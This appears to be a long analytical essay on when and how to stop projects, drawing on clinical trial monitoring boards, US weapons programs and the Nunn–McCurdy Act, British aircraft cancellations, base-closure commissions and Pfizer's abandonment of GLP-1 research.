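*Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a trial of a more aggressive way of using ventilators to open up patients' lungs. The trial's committee looked at the results after 172 and 344 deaths, and would treat the method as clearly harmful if it increased mortality with a p-value below 0.01 (a z-score of about 2.6). The trial ran to its end, and 55.3% of patients treated with the new method died within 28 days, compared with 49.3% of the others. A threshold strict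 enough to avoid false alarms can therefore let a harmful treatment continue for years.

DeMets, Pocock and Julian, in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, consider decisions about whether to stop a trial when the results trend against the treatment among the hardest a committee faces. Statistics can help show when a drug is no longer likely to prove beneficial and when the results have moved from neutral to harmful. The committee must decide whether to stop at the first point or wait for the second. Waiting exposes more patients to possible harm, but if doctors already use the treatment, stopping early may leave them unconvinced that it is dangerous.

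Stopping for futility means stopping because the trial is unlikely to succeed even if it runs to the end. The committee estimates the chance of success from the results so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. If a share t of the data is in and the current score is z, the chance that the final score will exceed 1.96 is

1 − Φ[(1.96 − z√t − θ(1 − t)) ÷ √(1 − t)]

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and θ is the z-score expected at the end of the trial if the assumed effect is correct.

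Suppose a trial designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a useful effect is halfway through, and the two groups have done equally well, so z is zero. If the committee assumes the drug does nothing, θ is zero and the chance of success is about 0.3%. If it assumes the useful effect is real and the first half was unlucky, θ is 3.24 and the chance is about 32%. The data are the same in both calculations, so the reliability of a futility rule depends on what it assumes about the rest of the trial.

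In an example from Applied Clinical Trials, the committee would recommend stopping a 1,200-person trial if the drug showed no advantage after 600 people. Business considerations can influence the threshold the sponsor chooses. If the drug would have a small market, the sponsor might choose a threshold that ends the trial sooner to limit its losses.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, which raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, would prevent heart attacks, and had reportedly invested $800 million in it. The company badly needed the drug to succeed. According to the Sun Journal, patent expirations would cost Pfizer $14 billion in annual sales between 2005 and 2007, and Lipitor, which had brought in $12.2 billion the previous year, could lose its protection by 2010.

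The main trial, ILLUMINATE, compared about 7,500 people taking torcetrapib and Lipitor with about 7,500 taking Lipitor alone. It was due to end in 2009, and an independent board reviewed the results every month. Patient Care reported that in the last week of November 2006, an executive told investors that Pfizer was preparing to apply for approval. On Saturday, December 2, Pfizer announced that the board had recommended stopping the trial because of deaths and cardiovascular events. In a statement carried by BioSpace, the company said it had learned of the recommendation that day and had ended both the trial and the drug's entire development program. The Mail & Guardian reported that the news had arrived on Friday, but even then Pfizer took only about a day to end its most important project.

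The board had found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others. The z-score is

(82 − 51) ÷ √133 = 2.7

A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time, so it would have crossed a harm threshold like the one in the ventilator trial. If torcetrapib had prevented that many deaths, the result would have fallen well short of the z-score of 3.23 that O'Brien–Fleming requires at the second of five looks. NEJM Clinician reports a median follow-up of 550 days, about a third of the planned average of four and a half years.

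The decision to stop was easier because Pfizer's executives had praised torcetrapib without knowing about the deaths. They could stop the project without admitting they had ignored bad results. The FDA lists this kind of protection among the advantages of an independent committee, which may shield a company from securities problems by keeping it blind to the results. Stopping also reflected less on the managers' judgment than usual, since even the chairman of the trial's steering committee called the finding "totally unexpected".

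### Aducanumab

Biogen's aducanumab was an antibody that removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each enrolled about 1,640 people with early disease, who received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. Researchers measured decline on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

Biogen had planned to run a futility analysis once about half of the patients had had time to finish the trials. The rule was to stop if both doses in both trials had less than a 20% chance of success. The analysis used data collected up to December 26, 2018, and on March 21, 2019, Biogen announced that it was ending the trials. Its shares fell by more than a quarter that day.

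The analysis had assumed that the drug's effect in the remaining patients would match its average effect across the two trials. But the trials had begun to diverge, with EMERGE looking better than ENGAGE. In a simplified example, suppose two trials are halfway through, with z-scores of 1.4 and −1. The better trial has about a 51% chance of success if it continues on its own trend, but about a 12% chance, below Biogen's limit, if its remaining patients follow the average of the two trends.

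More results had also arrived between December and March. On October 22, 2019, Biogen announced that a new analysis of the larger dataset had reversed its conclusion and that it would seek approval. People on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on the placebo in EMERGE, a difference of 0.39 points, but 2% more in ENGAGE. Biogen attributed the difference between the trials largely to dosing, because it had raised the dose for some patients partway through and more patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE had received the full amount.

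This explanation may be right, but Biogen found it after seeing the results, which is what blinding is meant to prevent. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that EMERGE wasn't adequate primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency still approved aducanumab in June 2021, through a faster route that relied on the drug's removal of amyloid, but required another trial to confirm that it helped patients. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending that trial.

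It is therefore unclear whether ending the trials in March 2019 was a mistake. Finishing them would have cost more money and exposed more people to a drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, but it would have produced better evidence than either side had afterwards. The committee could protect the trials only until the stop, after which the sponsor had the data and could decide how to interpret them.

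### Where the arrangement fails

A preset rule gives a committee a basis for calling a stop, but it works badly if its assumptions are wrong, as with aducanumab. Outside members help only if they are independent. Ellenberg describes a trial of Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer later withdrew because of heart risks. The chair of the trial's committee had significant financial ties to the manufacturer. Nobody can prove that these ties influenced the chair, but they gave people reason to doubt that the committee had judged the safety data strictly enough.

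Public sponsors can interfere too. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large American trials. Its officials saw the early results, refused to let the outside committee meet without them, and sometimes pressed it to change its recommendations. Some outside experts also depended on government grants, which gave them a reason not to argue. The institute has since allowed committees to meet without its staff. Ellenberg discusses letting the FDA or an ethics board reject members who are too close to the sponsor, but either would need more resources to vet them.

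People may not agree on which outcome to measure for a new technology. Torcetrapib's board could count deaths. If it had watched only cholesterol, the drug would have appeared to work as Pfizer wanted. The decision was much harder for aducanumab, because people disagreed about whether a small change on a scale mattered, or whether removing amyloid was a benefit in itself. For a technology whose worst effects have never happened, a committee may have only indirect measures to rely on.

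Rare disasters are especially hard to monitor. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each time someone uses a product, there is still about a 5% chance that 3,000 uses will pass without one. A drug trial can compare thousands of patients with similar patients who didn't take the drug, and stop after dozens of deaths to save the rest. Neither the comparison nor the early stop is possible if the first disaster affects everyone.

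Developers of a new technology also usually need to see how well it performs to build it, so a committee can't be the only group with the results. A company that already knows the results can prepare its objections before the committee meets. Overruling a drug committee is risky partly because the FDA can refuse approval. A company that needs no one's permission to sell its product can ignore outside advice with less risk.

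Timing problems are easier to fix. The FDA notes that a committee is of little use if a trial will finish before the committee can meet, and suggests planning a pause before each dose increase. Outside testers of AI models have the same problem if a company releases a model before they finish testing. A planned pause would help them only if the company agreed to wait for their findings.

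## Cost limits, waivers and budgets in US weapons programs

The Pentagon usually decides whether to stop a US weapons program, and it is also the customer. The members of a drug trial's monitoring committee, by contrast, have no use for the drug themselves. Congress has tried to limit the Pentagon's discretion with the Nunn–McCurdy Act, which requires a major weapons program to end if its cost rises too far, unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue. The cost limit is a kill criterion, and the certification is a waiver, an exception that lets a project continue after it has met the criterion.

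### Two levels of breach

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy led the effort to pass the law after the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile and other weapons ran well over budget in the early 1980s. They hoped publicity would force senior officials to ask whether a program was worth its higher price. At first the law only required the Pentagon to report overruns, which Senator John Tower compared to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

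The law covers major defense acquisition programs, the Pentagon's most expensive weapons projects. It uses two measures of average cost per weapon, one covering development, procurement and construction, and the other covering procurement alone. A program breaches the law if either measure rises far enough above its current or original official estimate.

| | Rise over the current estimate | Rise over the original estimate |
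|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

After a significant breach, the Pentagon has to explain the cost increase to Congress but can then continue the program. A critical breach may lead to the program's cancellation.

In the defense act for fiscal year 2006, Congress amended the law to measure cost growth against the original estimate as well as the current one. Before that, the Pentagon could avoid a breach by adopting a new estimate. For example, if the cost of a $100 million missile rose by 24%, just short of a critical breach, the Pentagon could make $124 million the new estimate. The cost could then rise another 24%, to about $154 million, without a critical breach. Under the amended law, a cost of $150 million is a critical breach however often the Pentagon changes the current estimate.

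The Pentagon can still revise the original estimate after a critical breach. If it keeps the missile and adopts $150 million as the new original estimate, the next critical breach comes 25% higher, at $187.5 million. A program's cost can therefore almost double before a second critical breach.

### The waiver

Since 2009, the law has presumed that a program with a critical breach will end. The Pentagon must find the root cause of the overrun and estimate what the weapon would cost with its present requirements and with looser ones. It must also estimate the cost of reasonable alternatives, and how much money it would have to take from other programs. The Secretary of Defense then has 60 days from the program's formal cost report to Congress to end the program or certify in writing that it meets several conditions, including these:

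- The program is essential to national security.
- The Pentagon's cost-assessment director finds the new estimate reasonable.
- The program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its management can keep costs from growing further.

The condition about other programs resembles the forward-looking rule, because it makes the Pentagon compare the weapon with what else the money could buy. But no outside body has to agree with the Pentagon's comparison. The national security condition is probably the easiest to meet, since few people would have approved a major weapon they thought inessential.

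When the Pentagon certifies a program, it must restructure the program to deal with the cause of the overrun. It also normally withdraws the program's Milestone B approval, which let it enter full development. Until the program regains that approval, it needs special permission to sign new contracts. The Congressional Research Service calculates that up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first suspicion of a critical breach and the certification. Critics of the law complain that by the time Congress hears about a breach, it has little opportunity to act.

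A program can breach its cost limit even when nothing has gone wrong. The Pentagon planned to buy 24,000 of one small bomb, then cut the order to 12,600 because it expected to use fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the average cost including development rose by 17%, a significant breach, because the development cost was spread over fewer bombs. Since 2012, a program with a critical breach can keep its development approval if a change in the number ordered explains nearly all of the increase.

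The cost of developing the bomb was already sunk, so the forward-looking rule would have excluded it. Because the law counts past spending, a program can breach the limit even when the remaining work is cheap and worthwhile. An overrun is a good reason to review a program, but it isn't enough to decide whether to stop. The law therefore needs some kind of waiver, though there is a danger that the Pentagon will grant one almost every time.

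### How many breaches end a program

The Pentagon reported 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015. At least three led directly to the termination of a program: the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, the VH-71 presidential helicopter in 2009, and a ground radio from the Joint Tactical Radio System in 2011. The Pentagon had announced the decisions to end both helicopter programs before Congress created the presumption of termination, so the presumption doesn't seem to have made termination common.

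A waiver can also just delay a program's cancellation. The Pentagon certified the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an amphibious armored vehicle, after a critical breach in 2007, but canceled it in 2011 while looking for savings.

Many breaches come too late for stopping the program to save much money. Of the 37 breaches of both kinds from 2007 to 2015, 20 occurred when the weapon was in production. By then the Pentagon has spent most of the development money, and the remaining money buys weapons it can use, so even a strict official applying the forward-looking rule would often continue the program.

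The law may do more good by discouraging overruns than by ending programs. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year over the ten years from 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. Managers who fear a critical breach may control costs better or start with more honest estimates. But breaches could also have fallen because the Pentagon started fewer programs or had already canceled some of the worst ones. Some analysts think managers also take steps to avoid having to report a breach.

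Some expensive programs are exempt from the Nunn–McCurdy cost limits because the Pentagon has put them on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covers 23 of the largest such projects. They will cost at least $49 billion. Of the 40 projects that GAO tracked on this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, a common cause of delays and higher costs. The Army moved its latest Chinook helicopter onto the faster route in September 2025. Officials said this would get aircraft to high-priority units sooner, but it also exempted the program from the cost limits.

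### Sentinel

The Air Force began full development of Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the roughly 50-year-old Minuteman III, in September 2020. In January 2024, it told Congress that Sentinel had a critical breach of its cost limits. A review estimated that a modified program would cost about $141 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. In July 2024, the Pentagon certified the program to continue.

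Officials say the missile didn't cause the overrun. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman's infrastructure but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). It must replace more than 600 facilities across five states, including silos and command bunkers, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026).

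The Pentagon withdrew Sentinel's development approval along with its official cost and schedule estimates. The Air Force then reopened some basic questions, and in spring 2025 it decided to dig new silos instead of refurbishing the old ones. It plans to build 450, and in October 2026 it disclosed that about 120 could be on land it doesn't yet own. This required an environmental study to supplement the one it had finished in 2023.

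Certification was supposed to mean the Pentagon had a reasonable estimate of the new cost. Two years later, GAO wrote that it was still unclear whether the estimates from the review were reliable. The designs of the silo and the launch control center were unfinished, and only about 18% of the software had been written. Four of the 15 technologies the program considered critical were mature. Several parts of the missile had shown problems in ground tests, although the Air Force regards the missile as the most advanced part of the program.

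The Air Force has also changed its tests. It originally planned to launch the first test missile from a silo, but the first five will now launch from a pad above ground, starting in 2027, and the first silo launch will follow in 2030. This lets engineers learn about the missile sooner, but it also makes the first flight easier and delays launching from the silo, which caused much of the trouble. Teams at X, who try to start with the part most likely to fail, would probably have put the silo first. The program is also building a full-scale prototype silo, which should reveal some construction problems before 2030.

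In February 2026, Losey (2026) reported in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that the Pentagon expected to decide by the end of the year whether to let Sentinel back into full development. Aviation Week reported in *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* that new cost figures weren't ready. On December 5, Wolfe (2026) wrote in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that an official considered approval near. Nearly three years after the cost breach, the program still had no approved cost estimate, though engineers had kept working and testing throughout.

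Delay has also made Sentinel harder to cancel, because the main alternative, the Minuteman III, is aging. The Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, and may run short of parts for test flights. This doesn't prove that the certification was wrong. If the United States needs land-based nuclear missiles for several more decades, it may have to replace the silos whatever they cost. A cost limit can force officials to consider whether the country needs the missiles, but they can't decide that from the cost alone. Cost limits are even less useful when a weapon works but people object that it is too dangerous, as some did with Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered missile canceled in 1964.

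### What happened to 312 programs

The Nunn–McCurdy figures show what happens after a cost overrun, but to learn why programs end, it is better to look at all programs, including those without overruns. *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol, 2017) follows 312 major programs that entered full development between fiscal years 1965 and 2009. It was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The study counts a program as canceled if it produced no complete weapons, or only ones used for development and testing.

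By this definition the Pentagon canceled 58 programs, or 19%. Half of them ended within 4.8 years of entering full development, but one lasted more than 19 years. The cancellation rate was 26% for programs shared between services, 23% for the Army, 16% for the Air Force and 14% for the Navy. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The definition of cancellation leaves out programs that ended early after delivering some weapons. In 24 of the 162 completed programs, the military bought less than half the number it had planned. The F-22 counts as completed, for example, although the Air Force bought only 29% of the fighters it had planned when full development began. The government also later revived some of the weapons it had canceled.

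McNicol also tried to establish who had initiated each cancellation.

| Who initiated it | Cancellations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 23 | 40% |
| Army, Navy or Air Force | 21 | 36% |
| Congress | 10 | 17% |
| White House | 4 | 7% |

The Secretary's office may not have initiated the most cancellations, since the study attributed to it every case with no evidence pointing to anyone else. The services' share is also hard to interpret, because a service sometimes cancels its own program when it expects the Secretary or Congress to do so anyway, and whoever cancels the program may get to decide where the money goes. Still, the services appear to have initiated more than a third of the cancellations, so they do sometimes give up weapons they want.

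### Falling budgets

The Pentagon canceled weapons programs more often when its procurement budget was falling. The budget fell from a peak of $183.9 billion in 1985 to $64.8 billion in 1994, in 2017 dollars, and the Pentagon canceled 21 programs between 1986 and 1994. It canceled another 11 between 2009 and 2013, when the budget fell to about 55% of its 2008 level. These two periods had 32 cancellations in 14 years, compared with 26 in the other 38 years, so the average annual rate was more than three times as high.

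This is unlikely to be a coincidence. In a simple model where programs are equally likely to end in any year, the chance of at least 21 cancellations in the first period is 0.3%, and the chance of at least 11 in the second is 4%. However, the model treats all programs as identical, and other things changed at the same time. The Cold War ended during the first period, and several nuclear weapons lost much of their purpose. Robert Gates, who was Secretary of Defense from 2006 to 2011, was unusually willing to cancel programs. In the late 1980s the government kept starting about nine programs a year although the budget was already shrinking, and the Pentagon eventually canceled 11 of the 27 programs that entered full development between 1987 and 1989.

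The early 1970s are a partial exception. Procurement funding fell by about half between 1969 and 1975, but cancellations didn't cluster. McNicol suggests that much of the earlier increase had paid for ammunition and for replacing aircraft lost in Vietnam, so the Pentagon could cut spending without canceling new weapons.

A smaller budget can raise A, the value of the best alternative, because keeping a mediocre program may then mean giving up something much better instead of another mediocre program. Under the forward-looking rule, a program can therefore be worth continuing one year and worth stopping the next, even though it has made steady progress.

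Budget cuts also give officials who already doubted a program a neutral reason to end it. The study can't distinguish this from a real change in priorities. Both explanations imply that weak programs survive in good budget years, when officials don't have to choose among programs.

### Cost growth is a poor predictor

Overruns do not explain which programs ended. In the data, programs with large overruns did not usually end early, and canceled programs did not usually have large overruns. The table shows the change in each program's average cost per weapon since full development began, adjusted for inflation and for changes in the number ordered.

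| Change in cost | Completed programs | Canceled programs |
|---|---|---|
| Rose 50% or more | 43 | 10 |
| Rose 30% to 50% | 19 | 0 |
| Rose less than 30% | 66 | 10 |
| Fell | 28 | 5 |
| Total with data | 156 | 25 |

The 43 completed programs in the top row overran by an average of 93%, and nine of them at least doubled in cost. Large overruns were somewhat more common among canceled programs, at 40% compared with 28%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

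The figures for canceled programs are weak. McNicol could estimate cost growth for only 25 of the 58, because a canceled program's final report usually omits the cost of finishing it. He had to use earlier reports, which miss any increase in the program's last months and may leave out increases managers already expected. If all 33 missing programs had overrun by at least 50%, the top row would contain 43 completed programs and 43 canceled ones, so even in that extreme case, half of the programs with large overruns would have been completed.

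Stricter approval procedures don't seem to have changed the cancellation rate either. After the Pentagon reformed its reviews of new programs in 1969, cost growth fell for about two decades, but cancellations didn't. McNicol offers two possible reasons. Some good programs may have started with bad cost estimates, and many cancellations may have had more to do with shrinking budgets than with failing programs.

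### Jobs, contractors and Congress

The people who gain from a weapons program have much more reason to defend it than taxpayers have to oppose it. Suppose a program costs $1 billion a year and the country has 160 million taxpayers. Canceling it would save each of them about $6 a year, and few would write to Congress about that. But a town that depends on a factory building the weapon could lose its largest employer, and its representative will hear about that from workers, local businesses and the contractor. If the contractor buys parts in many states, many members of Congress will hear similar complaints.

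This pressure doesn't always save a program. In 2009, Lockheed Martin had F-22 suppliers in 44 states, and a Senate committee had approved money for seven more of the planes. The full Senate removed the money by 58 votes to 40 after President Obama threatened a veto. Congress also initiated 10 of the 58 cancellations in McNicol's study. Members may end some programs for the same reason they defend others, since cutting a weapon built elsewhere frees money for one built in their own state or district.

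Some arguments for protecting a contractor are reasonable. The government is often a shipyard's only large customer. If the yard closes and its welders find other jobs, the Navy may have to pay a great deal to rebuild that capacity later. The Navy should consider the value of keeping that capacity when it decides whether to continue a program, but it should also compare continuing the program with other ways of keeping the yard busy.

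In November 2025, after years of trouble with an unstable design, the Secretary of the Navy cut the Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two. According to GAO, senior Navy officials said they planned to use $2 billion to find other work for the shipbuilder, Fincantieri Marinette Marine, and to train and keep its workers. That is a lot to spend on stopping a program, but it makes the shipyard's future less dependent on the frigate. Workers and their representatives have less reason to defend a bad design if they expect another contract.

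### Money spent and the cost of stopping

Supporters of a troubled program can also defend it by citing the money already spent or the fees the government would owe contractors for canceling it. GAO recommends that the Pentagon follow leading companies, which repeatedly ask whether a product's expected results are worth further investment. Such a review should ignore past spending. It should count cancellation fees, but at no more than their actual amount, because the government pays them only if it stops the program.

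Termination fees are often too small to change the decision. When the Army ended the M-10 Booker, a light tank, officials put the cost of terminating the contract at $65 million. If a similar vehicle had the same fee, and finishing it would cost $1 billion and produce $950 million in benefits, finishing would lose $50 million and stopping would lose $65 million. The fee would narrowly justify continuing. If the benefits were only $900 million, finishing would lose $100 million, so stopping would be better.

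### The April 2025 order

On April 9, 2025, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to review all of its major weapons programs and list poor performers for possible termination, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump order threatens cancellation for over-budget, delayed Pentagon programs*. A program would go on the list if it was more than 15% over cost or behind schedule, couldn't meet a key performance requirement, or didn't fit the Secretary of Defense's priorities. The Secretary would send the list to the White House budget office.

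The order is broader than the Nunn–McCurdy Act, because it covers delays and performance as well as cost, but it is also weaker. A program over the order's limit "will be considered for potential cancellation", whereas under the Act a program with a critical breach ends unless the Secretary certifies it. The order also measures cost and delay only against the current official plan, so a program with a recently revised plan can pass even if it is far over its original cost. Congress closed the same gap in the Nunn–McCurdy Act in 2006.

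Defense Daily's *Trump Order Targets Sentinel, Other Major Defense Acquisition Programs* identified Sentinel as a target of the order. But the Pentagon had already withdrawn Sentinel's official estimates after the breach, so it was unclear what the 15% should be measured against. By December 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to approve the program again.

Official schedules can also hide delays. GAO found two programs that had postponed their planned first operational use by about a year or more. Another eight had postponed tests or production decisions that must come before first use, but had not changed the planned date for it. A limit on delays will miss such programs if officials apply it only to that date.

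Three large programs ended, shrank or came close to cancellation in the year after the order:

| Program | Time in development | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| M-10 Booker light tank | More than 7 years | The Army terminated it |
| Constellation frigate | More than 5 years | The Navy cut it from 20 ships to 2 |
| OCX, a control system for GPS satellites | More than 13 years | The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025, and the Pentagon had not decided by March 2026 |

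The order may have encouraged these decisions, but there is little evidence that it caused them. In a memo dated April 30, 2025, three weeks after the order, the Pentagon told the Army to stop buying obsolete systems and to cancel or shrink ineffective or redundant programs. The Army ended the Booker under that memo. GAO attributes all three outcomes to long delays caused by development problems that the programs couldn't overcome. OCX had already cost more than $7 billion, so if a limit of 15% had determined whether OCX continued, it would probably have ended years earlier. Costs rose over the latest year for 46 of the 72 major programs with available figures.

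Outsiders will find it harder to judge how the Pentagon applies such limits in the future. The cancellation study relied on two Pentagon publications, the regular cost reports on each major program and an annual volume of budget figures. GAO notes that the Pentagon didn't issue a full set of cost reports for fiscal year 2024 and its budget office decided not to publish the volume for 2026. GAO's auditors could fill some of the gaps with internal Pentagon data and questionnaires, but most researchers can't.

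## Ending for good or keeping the option

An organization that stops a project must also decide how hard it should be to restart. Keeping the prototype, the data and some of the staff lets it resume cheaply when circumstances change, but also gives the project's supporters a reason to keep pushing for it. If the organization scraps the equipment and disperses the staff, the supporters will probably give up, but it may later want the equipment and staff back.

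### When shelving is worth the cost

Shelving a project is better than killing it if

q × W > S + L

where q is the chance of a worthwhile restart, W the extra value of restarting with what the organization kept, S the cost of storage and staff, and L the cost of continued pressure to resume. W is smaller than the whole value of the restarted project, because an organization that kills a project can usually start again from nothing. S includes whatever the equipment would fetch if the organization sold it now.

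Suppose a company expects a project to be worth $300 million if it restarts with the old prototype and $220 million if it has to rebuild, so W is $80 million. With a 10% chance of a worthwhile restart, keeping the prototype is worth an average of $8 million. Storing it for five years with a small staff costs $5 million, which leaves $3 million. But suppose supporters also have a 5% chance of talking the company into a restart that loses $100 million. That risk costs an average of $5 million, so the company should kill the project. If the chance of a bad restart were only 2%, shelving would be $1 million better.

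Keeping the option to revive a project also makes lobbying more worthwhile. If a contractor would gain $200 million from a revival, and a year of lobbying raises the chance of one by 10 percentage points, the contractor can reasonably spend up to $20 million on it. Once the production line is gone, the same lobbying might raise the chance by only one point and be worth no more than $2 million.

When an organization shelves a project, it often makes sense to keep only the records, because reports and test data cost much less to keep than a trained team or an idle production line. But records alone may not be enough to restart the work, as people trying to reuse shelved drugs have found.

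### Two aircraft that came back

On June 30, 1977, President Jimmy Carter canceled production of the B-1, a long-range bomber that had been flying as a prototype since 1974. He preferred to arm the older B-52 with cruise missiles, which would cost much less. But he let development continue, which kept the design available. The Air Force flew the prototypes until 1981, including a fourth that made its first flight in 1979.

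The B-1's manufacturer, Rockwell, and its supporters in Congress and the Air Force kept pressing for it, and Ronald Reagan attacked the cancellation in his 1980 presidential campaign. In October 1981 he ordered 100 of a modified version. The first were ready for service in 1986. That is quick for a bomber, and it would hardly have been possible without the prototypes and four more years of test flights.

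It is harder to say whether the revival was worthwhile. The 100 bombers cost about $20 billion in 1981 prices, and their defensive electronics had problems for years. Reagan's officials wanted them mainly to fill a gap until the stealthy B-2 was ready. But the Air Force has used the B-1 heavily as a conventional bomber since 1998, a role few people had in mind in 1977. Unforeseen uses like this make shelving valuable, but nobody can quantify their value when deciding whether to shelve a project.

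Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried and failed to cancel outright the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. He first tried in April 1989, a month after its first flight, to save money. Bell built the aircraft in Texas with Boeing in Pennsylvania, and members of Congress from both states led its defense. Congress put money for the V-22 back into the budget year after year, and Cheney tried to avoid spending the money until he gave way in the summer of 1992.

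Cheney could propose cancelling the V-22, but Congress controlled the money, so he couldn't end the program on his own. The contractors had good reason to keep their teams together and wait. Three years of argument also left the program too uncertain to plan properly while it was still spending money. Crashes killed 30 people during testing, in 1992 and 2000, and the V-22 did not enter service with the Marine Corps until 2007. The military has since bought more than 400 of them. Cheney's supporters can point to the deaths and the delay, and Congress's supporters can point to an aircraft that does something no helicopter can, so the case doesn't settle who was right about the aircraft. But it shows that a decision to stop a project is unlikely to hold when someone else can pay for the work.

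### Scrapping the evidence

Britain has twice canceled a military aircraft and then broken it up. On April 6, 1965, Harold Wilson's government canceled the TSR-2, a strike and reconnaissance aircraft, about six months after its first flight. Only one aircraft had flown, making 24 flights, and a second was nearly ready to fly. Workers broke up the production tooling and most of the unfinished airframes. The aircraft that had flown ended up on a gunnery range, where the military used it to study battle damage. Two others survive in museums.

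The destruction of the TSR-2's tooling is, by itself, weak evidence of a political motive. A manufacturer needs its factory floor back after a cancellation, and tooling for an aircraft that nobody will build is worth only its scrap value. Many of the TSR-2's admirers believe that ministers ordered the destruction to make sure no later government could revive the project, which would have been an effective way to end the lobbying.

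Nobody could restart the TSR-2, though some of the work survived. Concorde's engines, for example, came from the same family as the TSR-2's. Britain still needed a strike aircraft and chose the American F-111, but canceled that order in January 1968.

The Nimrod MRA4, a submarine-hunting aircraft, is the more expensive case. BAE Systems was rebuilding older Nimrod fuselages with new wings, engines and electronics. The work ran years late, and the government cut its order from 21 aircraft to nine. By October 2010, it had spent more than £3 billion. It canceled the aircraft that month in a defense review, expecting to save about £2 billion over ten years by not operating them. Contractors began cutting up the airframes within about three months, despite protests from former military chiefs.

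The Ministry of Defence said it dismantled the aircraft quickly to limit costs. They had unresolved safety defects and contained secret equipment that would have had to be removed or guarded. Storage would also have preserved nine hand-rebuilt airframes, each slightly different, that only one company had the skills to work on. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that S was high and q low. But the government also knew it was giving up its only aircraft for searching large areas of ocean for submarines, and over the next few years it had to ask allies to send theirs.

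In November 2015 the government announced that it would buy nine Boeing P-8 Poseidons for the same job. The first reached Scotland in February 2020, more than nine years after the cancellation. Scrapping the Nimrods had ended the debate over that aircraft but had not settled whether Britain needed one like it. When an organization destroys equipment, it gives up only that design, and it has to pay for another if the need returns.

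### Closing bases as a single list

The United States made unpopular military base closures final without demolishing anything first. From 1977, a law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the environmental effects before closing a large base. Members used the delay to protect bases in their districts, and the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade. Congress then created a base-closure commission in 1988, and in 1990 it passed a law setting out the procedure used in later rounds of closures.

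The Pentagon proposes a list of bases to close or shrink, following criteria published in advance. An independent commission holds hearings and can change the list. In 2005, it kept open a submarine base in Connecticut that the Pentagon had wanted to close. The president then accepts or rejects the whole list, and can send it back to the commission once. If the president accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

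Suppose the commission lists 30 bases to close, each in a different district. If the House of Representatives voted on them one at a time, their 30 members could trade votes until most of the bases were safe, since nobody else has much reason to oppose them. Under the commission's rules, they can save their own bases only by defeating the whole list. For a majority of the 435 members, they need another 188 votes from members whose own bases were left off the list. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the list, and Congress has never blocked one.

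The law also changed what happens if Congress does nothing. Cheney needed Congress to leave the V-22 out of the budget, and he lost every year that it put the money back. A base on the list closes unless Congress passes a resolution blocking the closures. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

However, the procedure works only if people trust that the list is final for everyone. In 1995 President Bill Clinton accepted the list but planned to keep much of the work at two large maintenance depots, in California and Texas, by hiring private contractors to do it. Many Republicans saw this as a favor to two states with many votes, and Congress allowed no further round until 2005. That round cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion, and Congress has since refused several requests for another.

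A research organization could decide all its proposed cancellations in a single vote. This would suit a ministry with many programs and many defenders better than a company with one large project, because a list with only one cancellation gives people who oppose it no other reason to support the list.

### How Pfizer gave up on GLP-1

A wrong stop ends a project that would have been worth finishing. The decision may still have been sound, because a manager can weigh the evidence correctly and be unlucky. The best-known example concerns GLP-1, a gut hormone whose effects today's obesity drugs imitate. In a 2025 poll, about one in eight Americans said they were taking one of these drugs.

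In the late 1980s a start-up that included the Harvard physician Jeffrey Flier worked on GLP-1 as a treatment for diabetes. Pfizer paid for trials in people, which found that the hormone lowered blood sugar and slowed the emptying of the stomach. According to Flier, quoted in Bylund's *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades*, senior leaders at Pfizer had decided that "there would never be another injectable therapy for diabetes other than insulin", and never explained why. Flier was "dumbfounded", because the early results were good and Pfizer had been quick to invest. Pfizer withdrew in 1991, and the start-up shut down.

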